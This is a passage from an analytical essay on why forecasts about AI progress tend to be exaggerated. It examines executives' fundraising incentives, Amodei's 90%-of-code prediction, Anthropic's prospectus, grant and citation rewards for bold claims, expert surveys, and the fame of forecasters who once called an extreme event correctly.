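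The exaggeration is the same size for every p. With the original numbers, a speaker who privately believes 60% says 80%, and one who believes 10% says 30%. The second speaker triples the probability, so the distortion is proportionally largest for unlikely outcomes, which are also what people tend to forecast just after a breakthrough.

Investors may know all this and allow for it. Suppose they subtract 20 points from whatever they hear. They then correctly understand a speaker who believes 50% and says 70%. The speaker still has a reason to exaggerate, because if the same speaker said 50%, investors would take it to mean 30%, and the speaker would lose $800,000 of benefit to save $400,000 in costs. So everyone goes on exaggerating, and each speaker pays $400,000 even though nobody is deceived. Honest speakers suffer most, because investors discount their forecasts as well.

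The discount also works only if investors know how much to subtract. If half of all speakers add 10 points and the other half add 30, investors who can't tell them apart might subtract 20 from everyone. They would then rate the first group 10 points too low and the second 10 points too high, and give too much money to the second. Even an investor who knows that a speaker adds 30 points can't always tell what the speaker believes, because the speaker will say 100% whether they believe 85% or 99%.

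Real executives seldom state probabilities, and the consequences of a wrong forecast may come years later, after they have raised the money. The model is most useful for suggesting what to look at. Under the model, exaggeration should grow when the need for money is urgent, as Winston said it did, and shrink when somebody checks the forecast and remembers who made it.

### Competition between forecasters

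Forecasters can have a reason to exaggerate even when their rewards depend on accuracy. LeCompte's *Why Gurus Go to Extremes* summarizes a 2007 paper in which Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler used game theory to study forecasters who want to outdo one another. They showed that such forecasters rationally state extreme probabilities, as if they were overconfident, whatever they privately believe. The more competitive the forecasters are, the more extreme the probabilities they state.

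In a simplified case, two forecasters both believe that an event is 70% likely, and a prize goes to whichever of them turns out to be closer. If both say 70%, they tie, and each has an even chance of the prize. If one says 71%, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The other then has a reason to say 72%, and so on until both say 100%. Neither gains by going lower at that point, because the forecaster who does so wins only if the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. The competition has also made the forecasts worse. The expected penalty, measured as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), has risen from 0.21 to 0.30 for each forecaster.

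If both forecasters had believed 30%, competition would have driven their stated probabilities down to zero. Competition can therefore produce confident pessimists as well as confident optimists, whereas the need for investment mostly pushes forecasts upwards. The two problems also need different corrections. Lichtendahl and Winkler advise people who use competitive forecasts to move the stated probabilities towards 50%. If a company gives its own ambitious plan a 30% chance of success, this would mean raising the number, when it should be lowered if the company is exaggerating to attract money.

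Their result probably describes pundits and tournament entrants better than company executives. Executives compete for investors' money and for staff, and they get both long before anyone knows whose forecast was more accurate.

### Amodei and the 90% of code

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he thought AI would be writing 90% of code "in three to six months" (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). In 12 months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still have to specify what the software should do and make the overall design decisions.

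The forecast has a number and a deadline, which makes it better than most. But Amodei did not say whose code he meant, or what counts as code. Fortune (2025) reported it as 90% of all the code produced, and a photo caption in the article changed his "may" about the following year to "will". If he meant code at Anthropic, which is the charitable reading, people could check the forecast.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* did so just over seven months later. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, drew on private conversations with Anthropic employees and Amodei's public remarks. It estimated that AI had written about half of the lines that Anthropic's staff merged (added to the code the company shares or puts into use). The figure was around 90% on a minority of teams. The company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% when counting all code that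 was at all useful, including scripts run once and thrown away.

By then Amodei had told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether AI was writing 90% of all the company's code, he said it was on many teams, but "not uniformly". Journalists repeated the first statement. Redwood criticizes him less for the missed deadline than for failing to correct the record clearly when he had an incentive to let people think the forecast had come true.

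The share of code written by Claude kept rising. In January 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic put it at "pretty much 100%" for the whole company, as Fortune (2026) reported, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a figure of more than 80% for May 2026. The two figures don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic explains that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code, while the lower figure covers only lines merged into production. It also calls the lower figure conservative, because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and some of the lines not credited to Claude were generated automatically rather than written by people.

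In an amended prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, Anthropic stated that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (Europa Press, *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic*, 2026). That was 18 months after the forecast and a year after its later deadline. On the generous measure, the forecast may have been only a month or two late, or even on time. As a forecast about all the world's code, it had not come true by its deadline.

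Even a correct figure would be less informative than it seems, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code, which raises AI's share of the code without raising useful output by much. Redwood guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI wrote 90% of the code. One reader of its post doubted this and would have expected at least a fourfold gain, since good companies still review what their developers merge.

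Anthropic's figures for its staff's productivity gains vary widely with the measure, so a company that wants to impress has several to choose from. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was a fourfold increase in output, which Anthropic also thought was somewhat too high. In the amended prospectus, the average amount of code per engineer from July to September was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Output may have risen sharply over the summer, or a few very heavy users may have pulled the average far above the typical figure.

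### Altman and the agents

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself instead of only answering questions. Altman's forecast is harder to score than Amodei's because he wrote "may", referred only to the first agents, and did not define a material change.

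*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's public scorecard of prominent predictions, lists both forecasts as missed. Whether Altman's forecast missed depends on the workplace. Even the best agent failed almost every freelance project in the Remote Labor Index that October. But if Redwood's estimate is right, AI was writing half of the merged code at Anthropic that month, and it is hard to say that nothing material had changed there. It might be fair to say that agents had joined a few software teams and hardly any other workplaces.

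Only five forecasts on the scorecard had been settled by September 2026, and four of them were wrong. The correct one came from a bet between two AI safety researchers, who were not selling anything, over whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Five forecasts chosen for their prominence can't show that people with products to sell forecast less accurately.

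### Spending as an implied forecast

A company's spending may be better evidence of what it expects than its public statements. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports from the prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal nearly 12 years of revenue.

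Anthropic's $800 billion in contracts imply that it expects to grow, and we can estimate roughly how much. If it spreads the $800 billion over ten years and spends half its revenue on computing, it needs average revenue of $160 billion a year, about 2.4 times the third-quarter rate. Over five years, it would need $320 billion a year, nearly five times that rate.

This is stronger evidence of belief than a remark on stage, but we can easily read too much into it. A gamble can be worth taking even if it will probably fail. Leaving aside interest and aversion to risk, a company that spends $100 billion for a 20% chance at $500 billion breaks even on average. An outsider who treats the spending as a median forecast would conclude that the company expects to win, when it may privately expect to lose. Fear of rivals can also make spending a poor guide to what a company expects. On Mowshowitz's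 reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's central plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its competitors if this fails. A company in that position might spend heavily on a plan it doubts.

Spending also restarts the promise cycle. Anthropic's cash covers about a sixth of its commitments, so the rest has to come from customers, lenders or new investors. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, the company proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. That would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, and the total would still be less than a quarter of what it has committed. The commitments may show that Anthropic's executives believe their forecasts, but they also give the executives a strong reason to persuade others.

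### What the law punishes

In the model, people exaggerate less when doing so harms them more, and punishment is one way to increase that harm. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of the shopping app Nate with fraud. They allege that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines did so by hand.

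These cases concern what a product could already do. A forecast that turns out wrong is much harder to punish, because somebody has to show that the speaker didn't believe it or left out something important. US law also protects listed companies from many investor lawsuits over forecasts if they label them as forecasts and add meaningful warnings. This protection doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares to the public. In the model, c is high for false claims about the present and low for most claims about the future, so we should expect sales pitches to shift toward forecasts.

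Anthropic's prospectus is therefore better evidence than its executives' remarks, though its cover carries the usual notice that the SEC has not judged its accuracy. The deterrent to false statements is the risk of being sued later. Redwood similarly said it trusts Anthropic's precise statements in official technical documents, which more people check, but would not put much trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks.

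But forecasts in official documents can still be vague. According to Europa Press, Anthropic wrote that it could "imminently" reach the point that its safety policy defines as a drastic acceleration of progress due to AI. It based this on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. The company presents the acceleration as a possible danger, but an investor can read the same sentence as a reason to invest. The forecast would also be very hard to prove wrong, because it uses "could" and gives no date.

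### Knowledge or salesmanship?

Executives see AI models months before the public does, so a forecast that sounds like advertising may partly describe something that already exists. Anthropic had released its coding agent, Claude Code, a few weeks before Amodei's forecast. Until that release, Claude had written a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code. Anyone extending that trend in a straight line would have expected little change by October, but by then the share was about half. Amodei's date was too early, but he was right that a steep rise was coming.

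Amodei has also cited an earlier successful prediction. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he recalled that in 2019 and 2020, when AI models cost $1,000 to $10,000 to train, he and some colleagues predicted that models would keep improving as the cost rose to billions. Many people inside and outside the field disagreed, but the prediction held. Amodei chose this example himself, so it can't represent his whole record. Still, the company leaders' good results in Todd's comparison also suggest that they have some useful knowledge about AI progress.

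Inside knowledge should help most with forecasts for the next few months, because people who have seen an unreleased model can tell much more about what customers will be using by summer than about the world in four years. In the same talk, Amodei predicted with "maybe 70 or 80% confidence" that models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within two to four years. He based this on long-running trends, most of which outsiders can also follow. His access to Anthropic's models is therefore a good reason to take his forecast about code seriously, but a weaker reason to trust the one about Nobel Prize winners.

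Yet at least one outsider, Redwood, did better than Amodei on the code forecast, where his advantage should have been greatest. Redwood interpreted his "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance within six months, and estimated that its own expectations had given the actual outcome a little more than twice the probability that his did. Anthropic also warns investors that it may not recognise a sharp acceleration until after it has happened, because its data on the pace of progress arrive late.

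A speaker's errors over many forecasts are better evidence of motives than any single error. If an executive's dates are honest medians, about half of the events should arrive early. If nearly all arrive late, and the executive gains from early dates, salesmanship becomes a likely explanation, although optimism about one's own projects would produce the same pattern. Comparing public forecasts with internal plans and budgets from the same month could separate the two. The executive is selling if investors are told six months and the hiring department is told 18, and is too hopeful if both are told six.

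Researchers could also ask for forecasts from people who have the same access as a company's staff but different interests. Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. If they saw the same unreleased models as the staff and gave similar dates, the case that the staff's forecasts reflect inside knowledge would be much stronger. Researchers could also check whether a company's forecasts become bolder in the months before it raises money, since there is no reason to expect what its staff know about the technology to depend on the timing of fundraising.

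All of this requires forecasts that people can check. Redwood asked Anthropic to predict, three to 12 months ahead and with clear resolution criteria, which software tasks AI would do unaided and how much it would speed up the company's engineers. Redwood also worried that criticism like its own would teach executives to stop making specific forecasts, and promised to praise those who made them. That worry is reasonable, because critics could show that Amodei was wrong only because he had given a number and a date. If executives are criticized for failed forecasts only when those forecasts are precise, they will learn to use vague terms such as "imminently" instead.

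## How citations and grants reward bold claims

Most AI researchers never have to impress investors, but they do compete for grants and citations (references to their papers in other papers). Most universities consider citations when they decide whom to promote. According to the usual account of how academic rewards lead to bold expectations, papers on the winning technique attract more of the citations after a breakthrough, and researchers move towards it. Soon most reviewers of papers and proposals use the technique themselves, and fewer have a reason to point out its limits. The evidence supports some parts of this account much better than others.

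### Crowding around the winner

Researchers have moved towards large language models (LLMs), the type of model behind ChatGPT. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracked the topics of papers at five AI venues from 2017 to 2025, and at all five the ranking of topics changed abruptly after 2022. At one venue for language research, the number of papers on LLMs rose from a low, flat level to about 445 in 2025. Machine translation with neural networks, once the leading topic there, peaked around 2019 and then levelled off. The number of papers on older tasks, such as correcting grammar, stayed roughly the same while the venue grew. Some of this shift may be relabelling, since a researcher who now translates with an LLM may describe the work as LLM research.

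*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measured crowding by how much the terms in different papers differ. If p and q are the shares of a given term in two papers, and m is the average of p and q, the Jensen–Shannon distance d between the papers is usually defined by:

d² = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

The distance is 0 for papers that use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 for papers with no terms in common. Two papers that each use two terms equally often, and share one of them, are about 0.71 apart. The average distance between computer science papers fell at an almost constant rate, while the averages for physics and mathematics stayed flat. The study attributes the fall to computer scientists' increasing focus on deep learning and generative AI. The steady decline suggests that researchers were already converging on the same topics before ChatGPT,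 and that LLMs then replaced an earlier popular topic.

Citations are also very unevenly distributed. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, looked up the citation counts of the machine learning researchers who answered their 2016 survey. The mean was about 2,740, but the geometric mean was only about 365, because a few highly cited researchers pull the mean far above the typical count. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) similarly warns that a few "blockbuster" papers can raise a conference's total citations without any improvement in the median paper.

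Connections may also help papers get cited. *Beyond Content* (2025) examined 17,942 papers from three leading machine learning conferences and found that papers by authors at the centre of the collaboration network tended to rank higher in citations. But adding network position to a model that predicts citations reduced its error by only 2.4% to 4.8%, and central authors may also be cited more because they do better work.

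When many researchers crowd into one technique, their results can mislead forecasters even if every paper is honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 teams try a fashionable technique and 10% succeed, while 50 teams try a rival and 20% succeed. Readers will see 100 successes for the fashionable technique and 10 for its rival, although the rival works twice as often. This selection effect tends to make people too sure about which technique will win. Researchers may still have been right to move to LLMs, which were better than the older methods at a great many tasks.

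Researchers kept criticizing LLMs after adopting them, so the claim that nobody is left to report the limits is weaker. Research on what LLMs can't do is large enough to have its own survey, *LLLMs* (2025). Nearly 59% of the preprints it covers belong to the category for computation and language, the field that LLMs had taken over most completely. Reasoning failures were the leading topic there. Papers on bias and fairness made up a smaller share after mid-2023, while work on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, grew and then levelled off. The field is more likely to have lost people who know a rival technique well enough to tell when it might catch up.

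### Promotional words in grant applications

Grant applications offer a more direct test of whether strong claims win funding. *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) compared funded and rejected proposals, of which 13,520 went to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, 2,649 to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 561 to the US National Science Foundation. All the American proposals came from one university. The team searched for 139 promotional words, such as "revolutionary", "unique" and "groundbreaking", and found about one per 100 words in a typical proposal.

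At Novo Nordisk, one more promotional word per 100 was associated with about 46% higher odds of funding, after the team adjusted for the applicant's record, age and gender, the field, and the amount requested. For a typical proposal, this corresponds to a rise in the estimated chance of funding from 14.8% to about 20%. One more word per 100 means about 29 extra promotional words in a proposal of average length. The paper also reports a near doubling of the chance, from 11% to 21%, but by its own figures that takes about two extra words per 100. For the American proposals, the same calculation gives about 34% higher odds for each extra word per 100.

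Promotional words may have persuaded reviewers, or stronger applicants may write with more confidence. Peng and colleagues found that proposals with more promotional words also combined earlier research in more unusual ways, so the words were partly a sign of real novelty. But novelty by this measure had no significant link with funding at Novo Nordisk, so it can't explain why promotional proposals did better. When the team used software to replace the promotional words with neutral synonyms, a language model rated most proposals as less positive. This test involved no reviewers, so it confirms only that the words sound positive. A proper test would give reviewers both versions of the same proposal.

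*Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (2024), by largely the same team, found a similar link in 2,439 biomedical proposals. This is only limited confirmation because the team and the type of data overlap so much with those of the earlier study. Younger applicants, men and people asking for more money generally used more promotional words.

Scientists use more promotional language than they once did, but the size of the increase depends on how it is calculated. Wilcox reports in *Major, Groundbreaking Increase in Hype in Grant Applications* that 130 promotional adjectives were on average 1,378% more frequent in funded NIH abstracts in 2020 than in 1985. Peng and colleagues put the total at about 6,000 promotional words per million in 1985 and 13,000 in 2020, slightly more than double. Averaging percentage increases gives rare words as much weight as common ones,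 and a word that goes from one use to 50 has risen by 4,900%.

None of these studies singles out AI, and the proposals are mostly biomedical. Calling a method "revolutionary" is also different from predicting when something will happen. The results suggest that strong language is rewarded, but not that predicting human-level machines by 2030 would win more money than predicting them by 2050. The link may also have changed after 2022, when the Novo Nordisk data end. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) describes a study of American proposals and awards from 2021 to 2025, which found that growing use of LLMs had made ideas less original. If any applicant can use a model to write a polished and enthusiastic proposal, reviewers may learn to ignore the enthusiasm.

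### Citations for results that fail to replicate

A strong claim may attract citations even when it is wrong. Published results often fail to replicate, meaning that they don't appear again when scientists repeat the study. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 49.3% of 164 papers replicated, and that the median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the repeats. Some of the fall is regression to the mean, because the project repeated only positive results.

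Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared the citations of 80 papers that three earlier projects had tried to replicate. The papers came from leading journals in psychology and economics and from *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap did not close after the failures were published, and only 12% of the later citations that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy checked mentioned the failure.

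Before the replications, researchers bet on which results would replicate. They correctly predicted many of the failures, and the papers they doubted had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting, but acknowledge that they could not test this explanation.

Other studies differ on how badly citations track reliability. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers before and after a failed replication. They estimated that the failure reduced citations by 14%, from about 24 to 21 a year, and that the reduction grew over time. Their method needs about 100 failed papers to detect the initial drop reliably. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had only 40, so their earlier study could easily have missed a drop of this size. Even so, a loss of three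 citations a year would leave most of a 16-citation gap.

Across psychology, *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* concludes that citations do not predict whether a result replicates. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* finds that reproducible models from 2013 to 2020 got about 30% more citations, the reverse of Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's result. Unreliable results therefore don't always attract more attention, and none of this evidence comes from AI. But a forecast is harder to discredit than an experiment, because nobody can show that it failed until its date arrives, and by then it may have been cited for decades.

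### How an estimate becomes a forecast

Authors can also make a careful estimate bolder when they cite it. *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, estimated how many American jobs computers could do. With help from machine learning researchers, Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on these labels, using nine measures of the dexterity, creativity and social skill each occupation requires. The model estimated the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Occupations with a probability above 70% employed 47% of American workers, and Frey and Osborne called these jobs "high risk".

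The 47% counts all jobs in occupations that Frey and Osborne rated above 70% likely to be automatable, so it is not the share of jobs they expected to disappear. If half of all workers were in occupations rated at 71% and half in occupations rated at 69%, the headline would be "50% of jobs at high risk", though the average probability would be 70%. The ratings also concern what machines could do, while employers consider wages, laws and customers as well. Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated, but they did suggest that the high-risk jobs could be automated within perhaps a decade or two.

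Frey and Osborne's paper has more than 10,000 citations. Many news stories and reports shortened its result to a forecast that 47% of jobs would disappear within 20 years, although Frey and Osborne had written only that these jobs could be automated, and were tentative about when. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn made a new estimate for the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. They looked at the tasks that individual workers do, which vary a lot within an occupation, and put only 9% of American jobs at high risk. Ten years after Frey and Osborne's paper, American employers had about 20 million more people on their payrolls. This makes the popular version look badly wrong so far, but it is poor evidence about the original estimate, because a job can be automatable long before anyone automates it.

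Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's own result was also exaggerated when others reported it. Horizons' *Could science be heading in the wrong direction?* reported that papers that failed to replicate were cited "over 150 times more often". The real gap was 153 citations, which the original paper made easy to misread by describing replicable papers as "cited 153 times less". A paper cited 150 times as often as one with 200 citations would have 30,000. Times Higher Education's *Studies that fail to replicate ‘get more citations’* gave the gap for *Nature* and *Science* as 38 to 44 citations a year, but those figures are the average yearly citations of all papers in the two journals. Both mistakes could have been made in good faith, but both made the result more striking.

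### Do highly cited researchers expect faster progress?

If citations made researchers more optimistic, the most cited researchers should expect human-level machines soonest. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report asking four groups in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a lower bar than HLMI. One group was the 100 most cited living AI authors. The other three were members of the Greek AI association, attendees of conferences on the philosophy of AI, and attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The table gives each group's median answers.

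| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Philosophy of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |

The most cited authors were no more optimistic than the Greek researchers about the 50% date, and their median was ten years later than the AGI group's. They also gave a median chance of 50% that machines would greatly surpass people within another 30 years, compared with 90% in the AGI group. The AGI group had chosen to attend conferences about building general intelligence, so its optimism probably reflects self-selection.

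These differences are not robust. If we use means instead of medians, the 50% dates are 2072 for the most cited authors and 2073 for the AGI group. With only 29 replies, a few different respondents could have moved the result for the most cited authors by years. Müller and Bostrom pressed 17 of the authors who had not replied and got two more answers. Both were earlier than the group's median, but two answers are too few to infer anything about the rest.

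Larger surveys by the research group AI Impacts and its collaborators also found no clear link. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 machine learning researchers and received 352 replies. Neither citations nor years since starting a PhD predicted when a respondent expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The best estimate was that a researcher one standard deviation higher in (log) citations expected it about 10% sooner, but the margin of error runs from about 30% sooner to 17% later. So the survey rules out a very large effect but not a modest one. Forecasts differed far more by where respondents had been undergraduates, with a combined forecast of 30 years for those who studied in Asia and 74 for those who studied in North America.

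The 2023 survey was much larger, with 1,714 answers about HLMI, and Grace and colleagues again found no significant effect of citations or time in the field. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 57.8% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, compared with 56.3% of those with more than 10,000 citations.

Highly cited researchers are less likely to answer such surveys. In 2023, those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as researchers in general. People who did not answer the 2016 survey had more citations than those who did. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which used the h-index, a measure of both output and citations, found the same pattern in a 2019 survey. This probably distorts the average forecast very little. If a fifth of all researchers had at least 1,000 citations and expected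 HLMI ten years sooner than everyone else, their lower response rate would reduce their share of the sample from 20% to about 14%, and the average forecast would be about seven months too late.

### Changed minds or selective attention

Citations can make bold views more visible without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 researchers each write one paper, and ten of them expect a revolution within five years. If their papers get 30 citations each and the others get ten, the bold papers receive 300 of 1,200 citations. Someone who follows the citations will meet the bold view 25% of the time, although only 10% of the researchers hold it.

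The survey results fit this explanation better than the idea that citations make people more optimistic. But they compare researchers at one point in time, so they would miss a change that affected everyone. If a breakthrough raised the hopes of often-cited and rarely cited researchers equally, citation counts would still not predict their forecasts.

The errors in the 2023 survey are some evidence against such shared over-optimism. Conferences were already receiving large numbers of LLM papers that autumn, yet the researchers' median forecast for a problem like Navier–Stokes was far too late. They answered confidentially, with no grant or citation at stake, and were too cautious about at least this milestone. Academic rewards therefore probably affect what researchers publish, and what others notice, more than what researchers privately expect. This conclusion is tentative because the evidence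 that strong claims are rewarded comes from other sciences.

Researchers could test whether success changes what people believe or only what they say in public by collecting confidential forecasts from the same people every year and comparing them with the claims in their papers and grant proposals. If success changes beliefs, a researcher's confidential forecasts should shift to earlier dates after a paper becomes famous. If it changes only public claims, the proposals should become bolder while the confidential forecasts stay the same.

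## Why a famous success makes the next forecast persuasive

When a neglected technique finally works, the people who backed it early become famous, and audiences start asking them what will happen next. Asking them can be sensible, since someone who was right when most colleagues were wrong may have understood something the others missed. But in a large field, almost every unlikely idea will have some supporters, so whichever idea succeeds, its supporters will seem to have had foresight.

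Keohane (2011), in *That guy who called the big one?*, describes an economist who warned colleagues at the International Monetary Fund in 2006 of a housing bust, soaring oil prices and a nasty recession. One of those present thought he "sounded like a madman", but a year later events had proved him right. Keohane nevertheless advises against listening to people who have made such forecasts.

### One hit among many forecasters

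Suppose that every year a journalist asks 100 forecasters about an event that has a 5% chance of happening. Ten of them always say 80%, and the other 90 always say 5%. In most years the event doesn't happen and everyone forgets the forecasts. When it does happen, only those ten had said it was likely, so all the celebrated forecasters come from that group.

The ten have no information that the others lack, and the events they forecast at 80% happen 5% of the time. Their average squared error is 0.61, about 13 times the majority's 0.0475. Over 20 years, they still have a 64% chance of at least one hit, though their expected number of misses is about 19.

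The example assumes that the majority is right about the odds. If such events happened more than 42.5% of the time, which is midway between 5% and 80%, the ten would have the lower penalty and would deserve their fame. The assumption may not hold for AI, where most forecasters have recently expected too little progress. A single success can't show whether the majority or the ten are closer to the true odds, because the ten would have predicted the event either way.

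### Economists who called the extremes

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, two business school researchers, argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement.

NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* considers forecasters with imperfect information, such as an early sign that a product will sell well. Extreme outcomes are rare, so forecasters who take everything into account seldom predict them. Those who overreact to one sign predict them more often.

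An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose we measure a product's success in standard deviations from the average, and the early sign equals that success plus equally variable random noise. Because of regression to the mean, the best forecast is half the sign's value. A careful forecaster uses that half, while an impulsive one uses the full value. Both call a product a big hit if their forecast is 2 or more.

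If a product's success turns out to be 2.5, the impulsive forecaster has a 69% chance of seeing a sign of at least 2 and calling the product a hit. The careful forecaster calls it a hit only if the sign is at least 4, which has a 7% chance. The impulsive forecaster is therefore about ten times as likely to predict this hit, even though their average squared error over all products is twice the careful forecaster's.

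Two laboratory experiments were consistent with the theory. Denrell's *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013) reports that the people who won wild bets were on average the worst predictors, although others remembered them for their successes. Denrell told Warwick Business School that the wild predictions in the laboratory came from people who tolerated risk and being nonconformist.

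Denrell and Fang studied three years of professionals' quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the *Wall Street Journal*. The analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst overall accuracy. His forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other experts. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, was one of the few to foresee a period of high inflation. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two periods before that success, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

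Denrell chose these forecasters because they had no incentive to be optimistic. They may still have had an incentive to be extreme, since people competing for the top place in a ranking gain by forecasting differently from everyone else. In that case, some of the extreme forecasts were tactical rather than the result of poor judgement, but that did not make them more reliable.

In an unsigned post on Daily Speculations, a blog about markets, a blogger objects that the data cover only mid-2002 to mid-2005. That is fair, and the 41.5% describes a single person. Denrell and Fang counted a forecast as extreme if it differed from the average forecast by more than 20%, and found a correlation of 0.53 between correct extreme calls and average error. The blogger thinks this correlation would arise anyway, and it probably would, because anyone who makes many extreme forecasts collects both hits and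 large errors. But that supports Denrell and Fang's warning about judging people by their hits. It doesn't mean that a hit counts against someone whose full list of forecasts we know. If two people have each made ten extreme forecasts, the one with more hits is the better one to rely on.

Denrell also says that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke. That depends on how rare skill is. What matters, as Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022) show in *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, is the ratio between skilled and unskilled people's chances of success. In one of their examples, skilled people succeed 50% of the time and unskilled people 5%, so each success multiplies the odds that someone is skilled by ten:

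odds after n successes = odds beforehand × (0.50 / 0.05)ⁿ

If half of all forecasters are skilled, a single success raises the chance that a particular forecaster is skilled to 91%. If only one in 100 is skilled, one success raises that chance to 9%, two raise it to 50% and three raise it to 91%. These figures assume that the forecaster made no other bold predictions. Each bold prediction that failed and was forgotten should cut the odds that the forecaster is skilled nearly in half.

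### Political experts and the limelight

Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, published as a book in 2005, suggests that people who attract attention are often not the most accurate. Tetlock asked the experts to put probabilities on events, so he could score how far each forecast was from the outcome instead of only marking it right or wrong. Their 90% forecasts came true only about 70% of the time.

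Experts who usually weighed both sides of a question were less overconfident, with a correlation of 0.37, and received less public attention, with a correlation of 0.28. Squaring the correlations suggests that this style of thinking accounts for only about 14% of the differences in overconfidence and 8% of the differences in attention. Tetlock thought that causation ran both ways, since confident experts are more quotable and may also seek more attention. Fame could also make people more confident, and these correlations can't distinguish between the three explanations.

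Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that journalists seek out "hedgehogs", people with great enthusiasm for one big idea. On average, hedgehogs forecast less accurately than "foxes", who draw on many ideas and admit doubts. A breakthrough is likely to make this problem worse, because it puts experts who have devoted their careers to one idea in demand.

Academic standing may be no better a guide. In *Predicting experimental results*, 208 academics forecast the effects of 15 treatments in an experiment with online workers. Those with more citations or a higher rank were no more accurate, and 96% of the academics did worse than the average of the group's forecasts. The forecasts were about human behaviour rather than AI, but someone who follows one eminent person instead of the group's average will probably be less accurate.

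### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, doctoral students of Geoffrey Hinton, entered a neural network called AlexNet in an image-recognition contest. Hinton recalls in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* that their results were "much better than the existing technology". Hinton had worked on neural networks since the mid-1970s, and this success made him one of the most admired people in AI.

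In 2016 Hinton said on stage, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He then allowed that it might take ten, but said there were already plenty of radiologists, as reported in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* According to a magazine profile quoted in a forum on AuntMinnie, a radiology website, he compared radiologists to Wile E. Coyote, the cartoon character, who has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down.

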